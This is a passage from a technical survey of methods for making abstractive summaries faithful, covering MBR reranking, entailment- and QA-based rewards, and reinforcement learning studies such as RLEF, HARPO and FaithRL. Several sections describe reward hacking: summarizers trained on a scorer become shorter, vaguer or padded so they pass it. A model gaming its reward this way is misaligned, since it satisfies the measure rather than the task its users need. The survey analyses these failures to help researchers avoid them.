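Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, treat each pseudo-reference as a voter that rates the candidates. Let *q* be the rating that people would give a candidate, $u_j$ the rating from pseudo-reference *j*, and $\bar u$ the average of those ratings. The squared error of the average is then:

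$$(q-\bar u)^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(q-u_j)^2}_{\text{average error}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(\bar u-u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

For example, suppose people would rate a summary 0.4, and it scores 0.9 against one pseudo-reference and 0.3 against another. The average squared error of the two scores is 0.13 and their diversity is 0.09, so the squared error of their mean is 0.04. If the summary scores 0.9 against both because they contain the same invented detail, the diversity is zero and the squared error is 0.25. Adding more pseudo-references with that detail would not reduce the error.

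On XSum, Kamigaito and colleagues scored the summaries with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. The score rose from 54.2 with four pseudo-references to 55.2 with eight and 56.1 with 64, but going from 32 to 64 added only 0.1. They also used BERTScore as the utility, so these gains are not evidence of greater faithfulness.

### What the utility rewards

An entailment model can also serve as the utility, but the result depends on which text is the premise. Suppose four of the five pseudo-references for the Harwick notice match candidate A and only one matches candidate C. A perfect entailment model, scoring 1 for entailment and 0 for neutral, would give these averages:

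| Candidate | Candidate entails pseudo-references | Pseudo-references entail candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C (added price) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| D (copied sentence about the town hall) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E ("Repairs are planned") | 0.0 | 1.0 |

When the candidate is the premise, C ranks first even though no other sample mentions a price, because C entails everything that A does. Added details don't lower the score in this direction unless they contradict the other samples. When the pseudo-references are the premise, C loses most of its score because only C mentions the price, but the vague candidate E ties with A.

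Candidate D scores zero both ways, although a source scorer would rate it highly. Agreement can thus roughly indicate what a summary of this document usually includes, which a source score does not show. This could make summaries more informative without making them more faithful.

### Early uses in summarization

Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky revived the method for modern text generators in *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2022), under the name "crowd sampling". They used the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references, with BERTScore as the utility. The selection therefore favored candidates close in meaning to the other samples, without checking them against the source.

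Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, tested MBR decoding with BART on CNN/DailyMail. They used 30 ordinary samples as pseudo-references and drew 30 candidates separately at a lower temperature, which favors more probable words. They scored the chosen summaries against the human references:

| Method | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 43.98 | 88.04 |
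| Beam search, five beams | 43.16 | 87.82 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 as utility | 46.89 | 88.41 |
| MBR with BERTScore as utility | 46.04 | 88.68 |

Both versions beat ordinary decoding on both measures, and each did best on the measure it used as its utility. The study did not measure faithfulness, and CNN/DailyMail references are an imperfect guide to it.

The choice of candidates mattered too. MBR decoding also beat beam search when Bertsch and colleagues used BEER, a translation metric, as the utility. An earlier study with the same model and dataset had found the opposite, probably because it reused the pseudo-references as candidates and added outputs from other decoding methods. Bertsch and colleagues also cite a translation study in which MBR decoding increased errors in names and numbers because the utility was not sensitive to them. Summarizers could have the same problem, since many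 of their hallucinations involve names and numbers.

### Adding a source check

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combine agreement with a source score in a system called ConSUM. It works as follows:

1. The summarizer generates 16 candidates.
2. The same summarizer generates 64 pseudo-references by epsilon sampling, which draws tokens at random but excludes those with a probability below 0.02.
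3. MENLI, an entailment-based metric, compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference, which takes 1,024 comparisons per document. A candidate's average is its agreement score.
4. A second scorer compares each candidate with the source. This is either FENICE or FIZZ, which also checks a summary fact by fact.
5. ConSUM converts both sets of scores to z-scores, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the mean, and adds them with a weight *w* of 0.75 on agreement:

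$$S(h)=w\,Z\big(\text{agreement}(h)\big)+(1-w)\,Z\big(\text{source score}(h)\big)$$

The z-scores put the two scorers on a common scale, but they can hide how far apart a scorer rated the candidates. In the five-sample example, the source scores differ by 0.5 and the agreement scores by 0.2. Because the samples contain only two distinct versions, z-scores make both gaps the same size. The false version would then win whenever the weight on agreement exceeded 0.5, instead of 0.71.

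ConSUM's settings also appear to use the candidate as the premise and the pseudo-reference as the hypothesis, so a detail found only in the candidate would not lower its score unless it contradicted other samples. This may be why Soetedjo and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to get slightly higher MENLI scores.

The weight of 0.75 was chosen using an average of several metrics, including MENLI, FENICE and FIZZ, so the choice partly reflects how well the system scores on metrics it uses itself. Even by that average, FENICE without any agreement score tied for the best result on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, adding agreement improved the average.

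Soetedjo and colleagues tested ConSUM with epsilon sampling and with diverse beam search, which pushes the candidates apart, using BART, PEGASUS and T5. They also tested Llama 3 8B with nucleus sampling. "FENICE-0.75" is their name for the version that uses FENICE with a weight of 0.75 on agreement. The table gives average FIZZ scores for the selected summaries:

| Dataset and decoding | No reranking | Agreement only | FENICE-0.75 | FENICE only |
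|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, epsilon sampling | 39.36 | 47.26 | 52.44 | 55.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam search | 68.44 | 60.60 | 65.85 | 68.89 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 24.98 | 24.73 | 28.50 | 31.12 |
| XSum, epsilon sampling | 16.91 | 26.21 | 27.79 | 28.84 |
| XSum, diverse beam search | 25.05 | 22.90 | 27.51 | 33.23 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 22.11 | 21.42 | 24.35 | 27.38 |

FENICE alone, the source-only version, had a higher FIZZ score than the versions with agreement in every row, including the first, where the paper highlights a rise from 39.36 to 52.44. However, FIZZ works much like FENICE, which gives FENICE alone an advantage in this comparison. MENLI scores against the human references are mostly higher for the versions with agreement, but ConSUM itself uses MENLI as its utility.

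Results are mixed on UniEval, a general quality metric that none of these rerankers uses. On CNN/DailyMail, FENICE alone scored higher than FENICE-0.75 with epsilon sampling (85.18 to 83.34) but lower with diverse beam search (89.54 to 90.14).

The large gain with epsilon sampling also starts from a low baseline. Even after reranking, epsilon-sampled summaries scored 16 points lower than unreranked summaries from diverse beam search. Wan and colleagues had also found that random sampling made summaries less faithful. Length explains some of the gap. T5's CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged 89 tokens with epsilon sampling and 21 with diverse beam search, and shorter summaries have less room for errors.

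In one of the paper's examples, candidate summaries shared an error. The news article reported that a baby had been trapped under rubble for 22 hours after an earthquake in Nepal. Agreement alone selected a summary claiming that the father had searched for 22 hours before calling the army. FIZZ selected a different candidate with the same false claim, and adding agreement did not change its choice. FENICE, with or without agreement, selected a summary that correctly said the baby had been trapped for 22 hours.

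### The human ratings

For the human study, Soetedjo and colleagues used 50 CNN/DailyMail articles and summaries that BART generated with diverse beam search. The 13-point gain in the FIZZ score came from epsilon sampling, so the human ratings cannot confirm it. With diverse beam search, FENICE-0.75 lowered the three models' average FIZZ score from 68.44 to 65.85.

Three crowdworkers rated each summary from one to five:

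| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |
| No reranking | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Agreement only | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| FIZZ-0.75 | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |
| FENICE-0.75 | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |

FENICE-0.75 scored 0.08 points higher on factuality than the summaries without reranking. With 150 ratings per system, this is the same as 12 ratings being one point higher. Agreement alone scored 0.05 points lower than no reranking on factuality but 0.12 points higher on informativeness, which would fit a utility that rewards extra content.

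Soetedjo and colleagues report significance tests for the automatic scores but none for the human ratings. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they don't establish that ConSUM made the summaries more faithful. The claim that annotators consistently preferred ConSUM is also too strong, since FIZZ-0.75 was rated lower overall than no reranking (4.48 against 4.56).

The reported score overstates how much the annotators agreed. The crowdworkers also ranked the five summaries of each article, and Soetedjo and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, for each pair of annotators. They kept only the highest of the three values for each article and averaged these across the 50 articles, which gave 0.703. Three people ranking the summaries at random, without ties, would average roughly 0.35 by this method. An average over all pairs would have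 been more informative.

The human study also left out FENICE without agreement, which had the highest FIZZ score in every setting. The human ratings therefore can't show whether agreement added anything to the source check.

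## What happens when entailment becomes the training reward?

Reranking and MBR decoding can't help when every candidate contains an error. Using the entailment score as a training reward can make the summarizer produce faithful summaries more often. But it also gives the scorer's mistakes more influence, because training changes the summarizer in whatever way raises the score.

### Making above-average summaries more likely

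A neural network normally learns from calculations of how a tiny change in each of its weights would change its error. That doesn't work directly for a reward on a finished summary, because the summarizer picks whole words, and there is nothing halfway between "library" and "town hall" for the scorer to grade. Policy-gradient training gets around this by changing the probability of each summary. For a source *x*, one step works as follows:

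1. The policy samples a summary *y*.
2. The scorer gives it a reward *r*.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline *b*, an estimate of the policy's usual reward for this source. The difference is the advantage.
4. The program changes the policy's weights so that *y* becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

A larger advantage produces a larger change:

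$$\text{update}\ \propto\ (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here θ is the policy's weights, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in θ that raises the log probability of *y* fastest. The method would still work on average without a baseline, but much more slowly. An entailment probability is never negative, so training would raise the probability of every sampled summary, good or bad, and the policy could learn only from differences in the size of the increase.

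Suppose the policy writes just three summaries of the Harwick notice, and the baseline is its average reward, 0.67:

| Summary | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.23 |
| B (wrong building) | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.57 |
| E ("Repairs are planned") | 0.2 | 0.97 | +0.30 |

B becomes less probable, as it should. But training reinforces each sample of the vague candidate E more strongly than a sample of A, and a policy that maximized this reward would write only E. Entailment alone is therefore a dangerous reward, and both methods below add something to keep the summaries informative.

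### Using the reference as the premise

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a small recurrent network on CNN/DailyMail. Their baseline was the reward for the model's greedy output, the summary it wrote by always choosing the most probable word, so a sampled summary counted as above average only if it earned a higher reward.

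Their entailment reward did not use the article. The premise was the human-written reference summary, and the hypothesis was each sentence of the generated summary in turn. They averaged the entailment probabilities and multiplied the result by a length factor:

$$r=\frac{\text{tokens in output}}{\text{tokens in reference}}\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}P_{\text{entail}}(\text{reference},\,s_j)$$

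The length factor guards against very short outputs like E. Pasunuru and Bansal used the reference as the premise, reasoning that if the article entails the reference and the reference entails the output, then the article entails the output too. They had also tried the full article as the premise, but it worked less well, probably because entailment classifiers of the time had been trained on few long texts.

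That argument fails when the reference is unfaithful. Suppose the reference for the Harwick notice is candidate C, with its invented price of £200,000. Even a perfect entailment model would then give these rewards, counting words as tokens:

| Output | Faithful to the notice? | Entailed by the reference? | Length factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | yes | yes | 12/14 | 0.86 |
| C (added price) | no | yes | 14/14 | 1.00 |
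| D (copied sentence about the town hall) | yes | no | 10/14 | 0.00 |
| E (vague) | yes | yes | 3/14 | 0.21 |

The summary with the invented price gets the highest reward, and a sentence copied straight from the source gets nothing because the reference doesn't mention returned books. This may be rare on CNN/DailyMail, but it would happen all the time with XSum's references. The length factor also has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference can get the same reward with half the entailment probability.

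The average entailment score of the generated summaries, again with the reference as the premise, rose slightly, from 27.2% to 29.0%. In a human comparison on 100 articles, annotators preferred the final model on relevance 55 times and an earlier system 34 times. But the final model was also rewarded for including important words, and the relevance question combined importance, correctness and repetition. The preference therefore can't show that the entailment reward made the summaries more faithful.

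### Using the source as the premise

By 2023, entailment models could handle a whole news article. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses one to compute the reward, with the article as the premise and the generated summary as the hypothesis. The method, RLEF, needs no reference summaries during reinforcement learning, so errors in the references can't affect the reward.

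RLEF starts from a summarizer that has already gone through ordinary training on human-written references. One copy becomes the policy, and another, the anchor, stays fixed. The reward for each token combines an entailment term and a KL penalty:

$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{NLI}}+\alpha\,\log\frac{P_{\text{anchor}}(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)}{P_{\text{policy}}(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)}$$

The entailment term is zero for every token except the last, because the scorer can only score a complete summary. At the last token, it is the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary. The second term is negative whenever the policy gives a token a higher probability than the anchor does. Its average over the policy's own samples is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

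Adding up the tokens gives the reward for the whole summary:

$$R(y)=(1-\alpha)\log P_{\text{entail}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{P_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x)}$$

The weight α sets the trade-off between faithfulness, as the scorer measures it, and staying close to the anchor. Suppose a familiar summary has an entailment probability of 0.5, and the policy and the anchor are equally likely to write it, so its log ratio is 0. A rewritten summary has an entailment probability of 0.95 but a log ratio of −5, which means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the anchor to write it.

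| Summary | Reward at α = 0.1 | Reward at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 × (−0.693) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.62 | 0.8 × (−0.693) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.55 |
| Rewritten | 0.9 × (−0.051) + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.55 | 0.8 × (−0.051) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.04 |

The rewritten summary gets the higher reward at α = 0.1, and the familiar one does at α = 0.2. Their rewards are equal at an α of about 0.114, so a small change in α can reverse which summary the policy learns to favor.

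The formula also determines where training would end if it found the best possible policy:

$$P_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ P_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\cdot P_{\text{entail}}(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2. For a summary with an entailment probability of 0.95 and another with 0.5, the ratio of the first summary's probability to the second's is about 323 times what it was under the anchor in the first case, and 13 times in the second. The vague candidate E has an entailment probability of 0.97 and the correct candidate A has 0.90, so at α = 0.1 E's probability relative to A's only about doubles. Summaries like E stay rare if the anchor almost never produces them, but the penalty offers little protection if the anchor produces them fairly often.

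Roit and colleagues used T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, for both the summarizer and the scorer. Another network learned to predict the reward from the unfinished summary, and its prediction served as the baseline. They trained only this network for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because an inaccurate baseline could have damaged a summarizer that already worked well. A full run used 32 summaries per step, or about 640,000 in total, and took 17 hours on 64 Google TPU chips.

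### Results on XSum

Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles from the XSum test set, with three raters for each summary. They answered yes or no to whether the article supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured the main idea (salience), and whether it left out inessential details (conciseness). Even a slight deviation counted as a "no".

| Version of T5-XXL | Passed by the scorer | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
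|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered training data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Control phrase | 71.6% | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| XSum references | not reported | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

With the lighter penalty, the share of summaries that passed the scorer rose by 31 points, and the share that human raters accepted rose by 29. This is much better evidence than most reranking studies offer, because human ratings in those studies usually improved by only a fraction of the automatic gain. The scorer passed far too many summaries both before and after training. Its pass rate exceeded the human acceptance rate by about 37 points before training and 38 after, so training doesn't seem to have made the problem worse. The comparison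 is approximate, because the scorer was run on the whole test set and the raters judged only a sample.

Roit and colleagues report a margin of error of about 5.6 points for attribution, but this figure assumes that the three ratings of each summary are independent. Even with only 100 independent judgments per system, a 29-point gain would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The 12-point gain with the heavier penalty would be less certain. All three raters agreed on attribution for only 60% of the summaries, so borderline cases were common.

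Q², a question-answering scorer not used in training, also gave higher scores, with the score rising from 41.1 to 54.8 under the lighter penalty. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8. Because XSum's references are so unfaithful, this drop is probably a good sign.

The summaries also changed in ways that tend to raise faithfulness scores on their own. Coverage, the share of words copied from the article, rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, and the average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Density rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the policy wasn't copying whole sentences. The extra coverage could come from removing invented names and numbers, which aren't in the article. Roit and colleagues did not compare the policy with an ordinary model that copied as much, as Ladhak and colleagues recommend, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from copying.

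In the salience ratings, raters found the main idea more often after training, which is evidence against the worry that the policy had learned to write summaries like "Repairs are planned". However, none of the questions penalized leaving out a correct secondary detail, and the conciseness question rewarded it. The ratings support the claim that the summaries became more faithful and kept to the point, but they don't show that the summaries kept all the useful information.

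The ordinary model had much less to correct on TL;DR's Reddit posts, where 94.1% of its summaries already passed the scorer. RLEF raised this to 99.4%, and Q² rose from 74.3 to 77.6. The large gain on XSum therefore probably depends on XSum's bad references. Stiennon and colleagues' model, trained on human preferences, scored 94.6% and 74.2 on the same posts, and its summaries averaged 37 tokens, compared with 27. Roit and colleagues conclude that a general entailment reward can beat one learned from preferences, but they compared the models only on automatic scores, one of which was RLEF's own reward.

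### Why filtering helped less

The filtered model and the control phrase use the same entailment scorer, but without reinforcement learning. To train the filtered model, Roit and colleagues removed the examples whose references failed the scorer's check, which left 60% of the data. For the control phrase, they labeled each training article by whether its reference had passed, much as Rashkin and colleagues had done for dialogue.

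Filtering raised the human attribution rating by only four points, too little to distinguish from chance. The filter is probably too weak. If the training references resemble those in the human study, where raters accepted 23.6% of references, about three in five of those that pass the filter still contain something unsupported.

Reinforcement learning uses the same imperfect scorer more effectively than filtering does because it scores the policy's own summaries. If the policy tends to invent ages, some of its samples will contain invented ages, and each one the scorer marks down makes the policy less likely to do so again. Filtering removes some bad training examples but never penalizes the model for its own errors.

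### Shorter and less specific summaries

As the entailment rate of T5-Base (220 million parameters) rose during training at α = 0.2, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, since a very short summary contains little that the scorer could reject. With the same settings, summary length changed only slightly for T5-Large (770 million parameters) and T5-XXL.

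They suggest two explanations. A larger policy may be better at writing summaries that get both a high score from the scorer and a high probability from the anchor. A larger anchor may also be better at detecting uninformative summaries, and so give them a lower probability. The second explanation fits the formula for the best policy, where only the anchor's low probability keeps vague summaries rare. It is still a guess, because the policy and the anchor were always the same size.

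The collapse was avoidable. In the main results, T5-Base summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, the same as those from T5-XXL with the lighter penalty, and 79.9% of them passed the scorer, up from 52.4% before reinforcement learning. Settings that work for a large model evidently may not work for a small one, and researchers could not have spotted the problem from the reward curve alone.

A milder version of the same tendency appeared in the large model. Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 articles through training at α = 0.2 and examined 60 cases in which the scorer changed its verdict, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". Some summaries changed in more than one way:

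| Change | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Removed a detail, such as a place, time or reason | 27 |
| Made a different claim | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with something more general | 13 |
| Replaced a person, number or other detail | 8 |

In one case, astronauts who "landed in Florida" in the earlier version "returned to Earth" in the later one. In another, the later version kept the arrest of two people but dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter." The main event and the people involved usually stayed the same.

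So the policy often became more faithful by being less specific. This is the right correction when the article doesn't mention Florida. But the reward also favors leaving out a correct detail if including it lowers the entailment score even slightly. An entailment reward has no term that rewards including information, so only the anchor limits this loss of detail.

### Errors that the scorer passed

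Even with the lighter penalty, a majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries. Roit and colleagues looked at the phrases the raters had marked. In 28 summaries the problem was a local hallucination, mostly a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article. Five contradicted the article and five contained major inventions.

One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary described him as the Irish Ambassador. Roit and colleagues treat this description as true but unsupported by the article. Most of the 28 summaries with local hallucinations had passed the scorer, possibly because the scorer is a language model with 11 billion parameters that has learned many such facts and rates them as supported even when they aren't in the text.

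Training cannot remove errors of this kind. If the summary with the job title and the one without it both score 0.95, training does not favor the one without it. If the version with the title scores slightly higher, training will make the error more common. The errors left after training are therefore mainly the ones the scorer can't detect, which explains how it could pass 94.7% of the summaries while people accepted little more than half.

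### Comparing outputs within a group

Most recent work in this area uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no second network for the baseline. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same source, and each output's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

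If four summaries of the Harwick notice have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The method also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it usually adds a KL penalty like the one in RLEF.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in a faithfulness scorer. Rewards of 0.92, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90 produce the same advantages as the rewards above, although a difference of 0.02 may be only noise. If all four summaries get the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that source. A scorer that returns only "faithful" or "hallucinated" avoids amplifying small differences, but once most outputs pass, all four summaries will often get the same reward.

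GRPO doesn't by itself favor faithful summaries, and some recent summarizers trained with it get no direct reward for faithfulness. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards topic overlap and suitable length. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026), on dialogue summarization, uses a reward that combines word overlap, similarity in meaning, length and a score for following written principles.

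*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewards faithfulness using a scorer, a language model with four billion parameters trained to mark unsupported passages. A response with no marked passages gets a reward of 1, and any other response gets a negative reward equal to the share of its text that is marked. For example, a response with a quarter of its text marked gets −0.25. Removing the last unsupported passage therefore increases the reward most.

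They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model of the same size, with several combinations of rewards. The summaries came from 831 source documents that were not in the training data, and the writing and general scores come from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark:

| Reward | Summaries judged hallucinated | Creative writing | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.34% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
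| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing quality only | 24.31% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

When trained with only the faithfulness reward, the policy soon wrote shorter, more cautious responses, and its creative writing and general scores fell by about half. Training with only the writing reward more than tripled hallucinations. HARPO gives the writing reward only to responses in which the scorer flags no hallucinations, so good prose can't offset a hallucination.

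HARPO also starts with mostly creative writing tasks and gradually moves to summaries and questions. Reversing that order, with the same rewards, gave a hallucination rate of 9.64%, higher than before training. The order of the tasks seems to matter as much as the reward formula, although Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

The hallucination rates warrant caution because the same scorer supplied the reward and evaluated the results, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. On human-labeled summaries, this scorer detected only 61% of the unfaithful ones. A rate of 0.72% means that it flagged six of the 831 summaries, but the policy had been trained to avoid whatever the scorer flags. The true rate is probably much higher, and there are no human ratings to measure it.

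### Rewarding faithfulness in question answering

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on short questions about invented passages, then tested whether the benefit carried over to summaries. Using GRPO to reward only correct short answers made the model copy fragments of the source even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's average quality rating for the model's longer texts fell from 64.3 out of 100 before training to 23.5 after. The paper reports no faithfulness score for this version because the copied fragments made the measure meaningless.

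Their full method, CANOE, also has the policy write a longer answer and rewards it if the model can answer the question from that text alone. With CANOE, the share of XSum summaries in which MiniCheck found every statement supported rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 63.4% to 72.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. The reward did not use MiniCheck, and the training data contained no summaries, so these gains are harder than HARPO's to dismiss as a better fit to the scorer. GPT-4o also rated the XSum summaries higher in quality, so the models are unlikely to have collapsed into copying fragments.

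Other recent studies reward faithful reasoning rather than faithful summaries. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering a question about a passage, rewarding only the final answer can reinforce reasoning that the passage doesn't support. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, such a reward raised the correctness rating by 0.60 points but lowered the factual support rating by 0.43. The loss wasn't visible in the average of five ratings, which rose from 3.42 to 3.65. Adding a faithfulness reward raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 with little effect on correctness.

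Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found a similar problem in small reasoning models. With Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding only correct answers barely changed accuracy, but the share of answers that a language-model judge considered faithful to the passage fell from 90.1% to 81.8%. They then used a scorer to reward every supported sentence of the reasoning when the final answer was correct. The models began adding supported sentences that contributed nothing to the answer, which is the same failure as "Repairs are planned" in a longer form.

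To discourage this, Nie and colleagues subtracted a penalty for sentences that closely resembled earlier ones and another for repeated strings of words. When they used both penalties and had the model retry from the last faithful sentence whenever its reasoning went wrong, 91.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were faithful and accuracy rose by about four points. A summary of one or two sentences has little room for such padding, but a reward that counts supported sentences could encourage it in longer summaries.

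Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, study questions that a model may decline to answer. They prove, for a simplified model, that minimizing hallucinations alone leads to a policy that refuses every question. Their reward therefore depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered 60% of questions correctly and 30% wrongly, a correct answer scores 0.3, a wrong one scores −0.6, and declining an answerable question scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The method also gives reasoning steps that use the required evidence more credit in successful attempts and less blame in failed ones.

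Across three question-answering datasets, this method reduced hallucinations by 4.7 points on average compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods and increased correct answers by 1.6 points. But Gui and colleagues count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the text supports it, and their check on each step requires a list of the evidence needed to answer each question. Summarization datasets like XSum have no such list, so researchers would have to decide which facts a good summary should use before they could apply the method.

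## Can questions and answers supply the reward?

An entailment reward doesn't identify the unsupported part of a summary, and it doesn't fall when the summary leaves out something important. Questions drawn from the summary can locate an error, as Wang and colleagues showed with QAGS, and questions drawn from the source can reveal an omission. But Huang and colleagues note that these scores take a lot of computation. A training run may need hundreds of thousands of them.

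### One summary, two sets of questions

Candidate C for the Harwick notice reads: "Roof repairs costing £200,000 will shut Harwick library for six weeks from 3 March." Questions drawn from the summary test whether the notice supports it:

| Question from candidate C | Answer from candidate C | Answer from the notice | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which building will the repairs shut? | Harwick library | Harwick library | yes |
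| When will the closure start? | 3 March | 3 March | yes |
| How long will the repairs take? | six weeks | six weeks | yes |
| How much will the repairs cost? | £200,000 | none | no |

Three of the four answers match, so precision is 0.75, and the failed question leads straight to the invented price. Questions drawn from the notice test how much of it the summary covers:

| Question from the notice | Answer from the notice | Answer from candidate C | Match |
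|---|---|---|---|
| Which building will close? | Harwick library | Harwick library | yes |
| When will the closure start? | 3 March | 3 March | yes |
| What is the reason for the closure? | roof repairs | roof repairs | yes |
| How long will the work take? | six weeks | six weeks | yes |
| Where can people return books? | the town hall | none | no |

Recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The usual way to combine the two numbers is their harmonic mean, F1:

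$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.75\times0.80}{0.75+0.80}=0.77$$

Here are the results for the other candidates, along with a new candidate F, which is candidate C with "and the town hall will take returned books" added at the end:

| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| B (wrong building) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
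| C (added price) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| D (copied sentence about the town hall) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| E ("Repairs are planned") | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F (added price, plus returned books) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The vague candidate E has the same precision as the correct candidate A, so a policy trained on precision alone could learn to write summaries that say almost nothing. Adding recall removes that incentive but lets broader coverage offset errors. Candidate F contains an invented price and still ties with A on F1 because it mentions the returned books. A summary with a higher F1 is therefore not necessarily more faithful. One remedy is to give credit for recall only when every answer drawn from the summary matches the source, much as HARPO rewards good writing only in responses without flagged hallucinations.

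Questions can locate an error, but the methods below also make little use of this. They combine all the answers into one score per summary before training. If candidate C scores below average, training makes "Harwick library" less probable along with "£200,000".

### Questions from the reference summary

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a summarizer that selects words or short phrases from a news article. They made questions from the human-written reference summary by blanking out a word, such as a name or the main verb. An answering network then had to fill in the blank using only the selected text. An earlier version, *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), used one such question per reference sentence.

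The reward in the 2019 study has four parts:

- the average log probability of the correct answers
- the share of the reference's words that the selection includes
- a penalty for switching often between selecting and skipping, which would produce fragments
- a penalty for selecting much more or less than 15% of the article

This reward measures recall, since the questions test whether the summary contains what the reference contains. Errors in the reference do less harm here than with Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward. If a reference contained an invented price, the summarizer could not copy it, because it can only select words from the article.

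Arumae and Liu say that extraction guarantees a faithful summary. This is usually true of whole sentences but not of phrases. A system could select "Harwick library" from the first sentence of the Harwick notice and "stays open" from the last, which together mean the opposite of the notice. Highlighting the phrases within the article, as Arumae and Liu propose, would at least let readers see the text between them.

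The choice of question also matters. When the blank was a sentence's main verb, the answering network was right 34.9% of the time with no text and 36.3% of the time with summaries from a system trained without questions, so such questions barely test the summary. When the blank was a name, the summaries raised accuracy from 15.8% to 32.7%.

For the human test, crowdworkers saw news articles with a summary and filled in three blanks per article:

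| Summary | Blanks filled correctly | Informativeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 87.3% | 4.23 |
| Extractive, trained without questions | 53.7% | 1.76 |
| Extractive, trained with questions about names | 62.3% | 2.14 |
| Earlier abstractive system | 52.3% | 2.14 |

The gain of nearly nine points is encouraging, but the test used only 20 articles per system, and different articles for each, so some of the gain could come from easier articles. The test also resembles the training reward, except that people answer the questions instead of a network. It measures whether the summary helps readers find particular facts, and nobody rated whether the summaries were faithful.

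### Questions from the article

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) made questions by blanking out names in the article, so the questions required no reference summary. They then used a question-answering model to find the answers in the generated summary. One score was the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the other was the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

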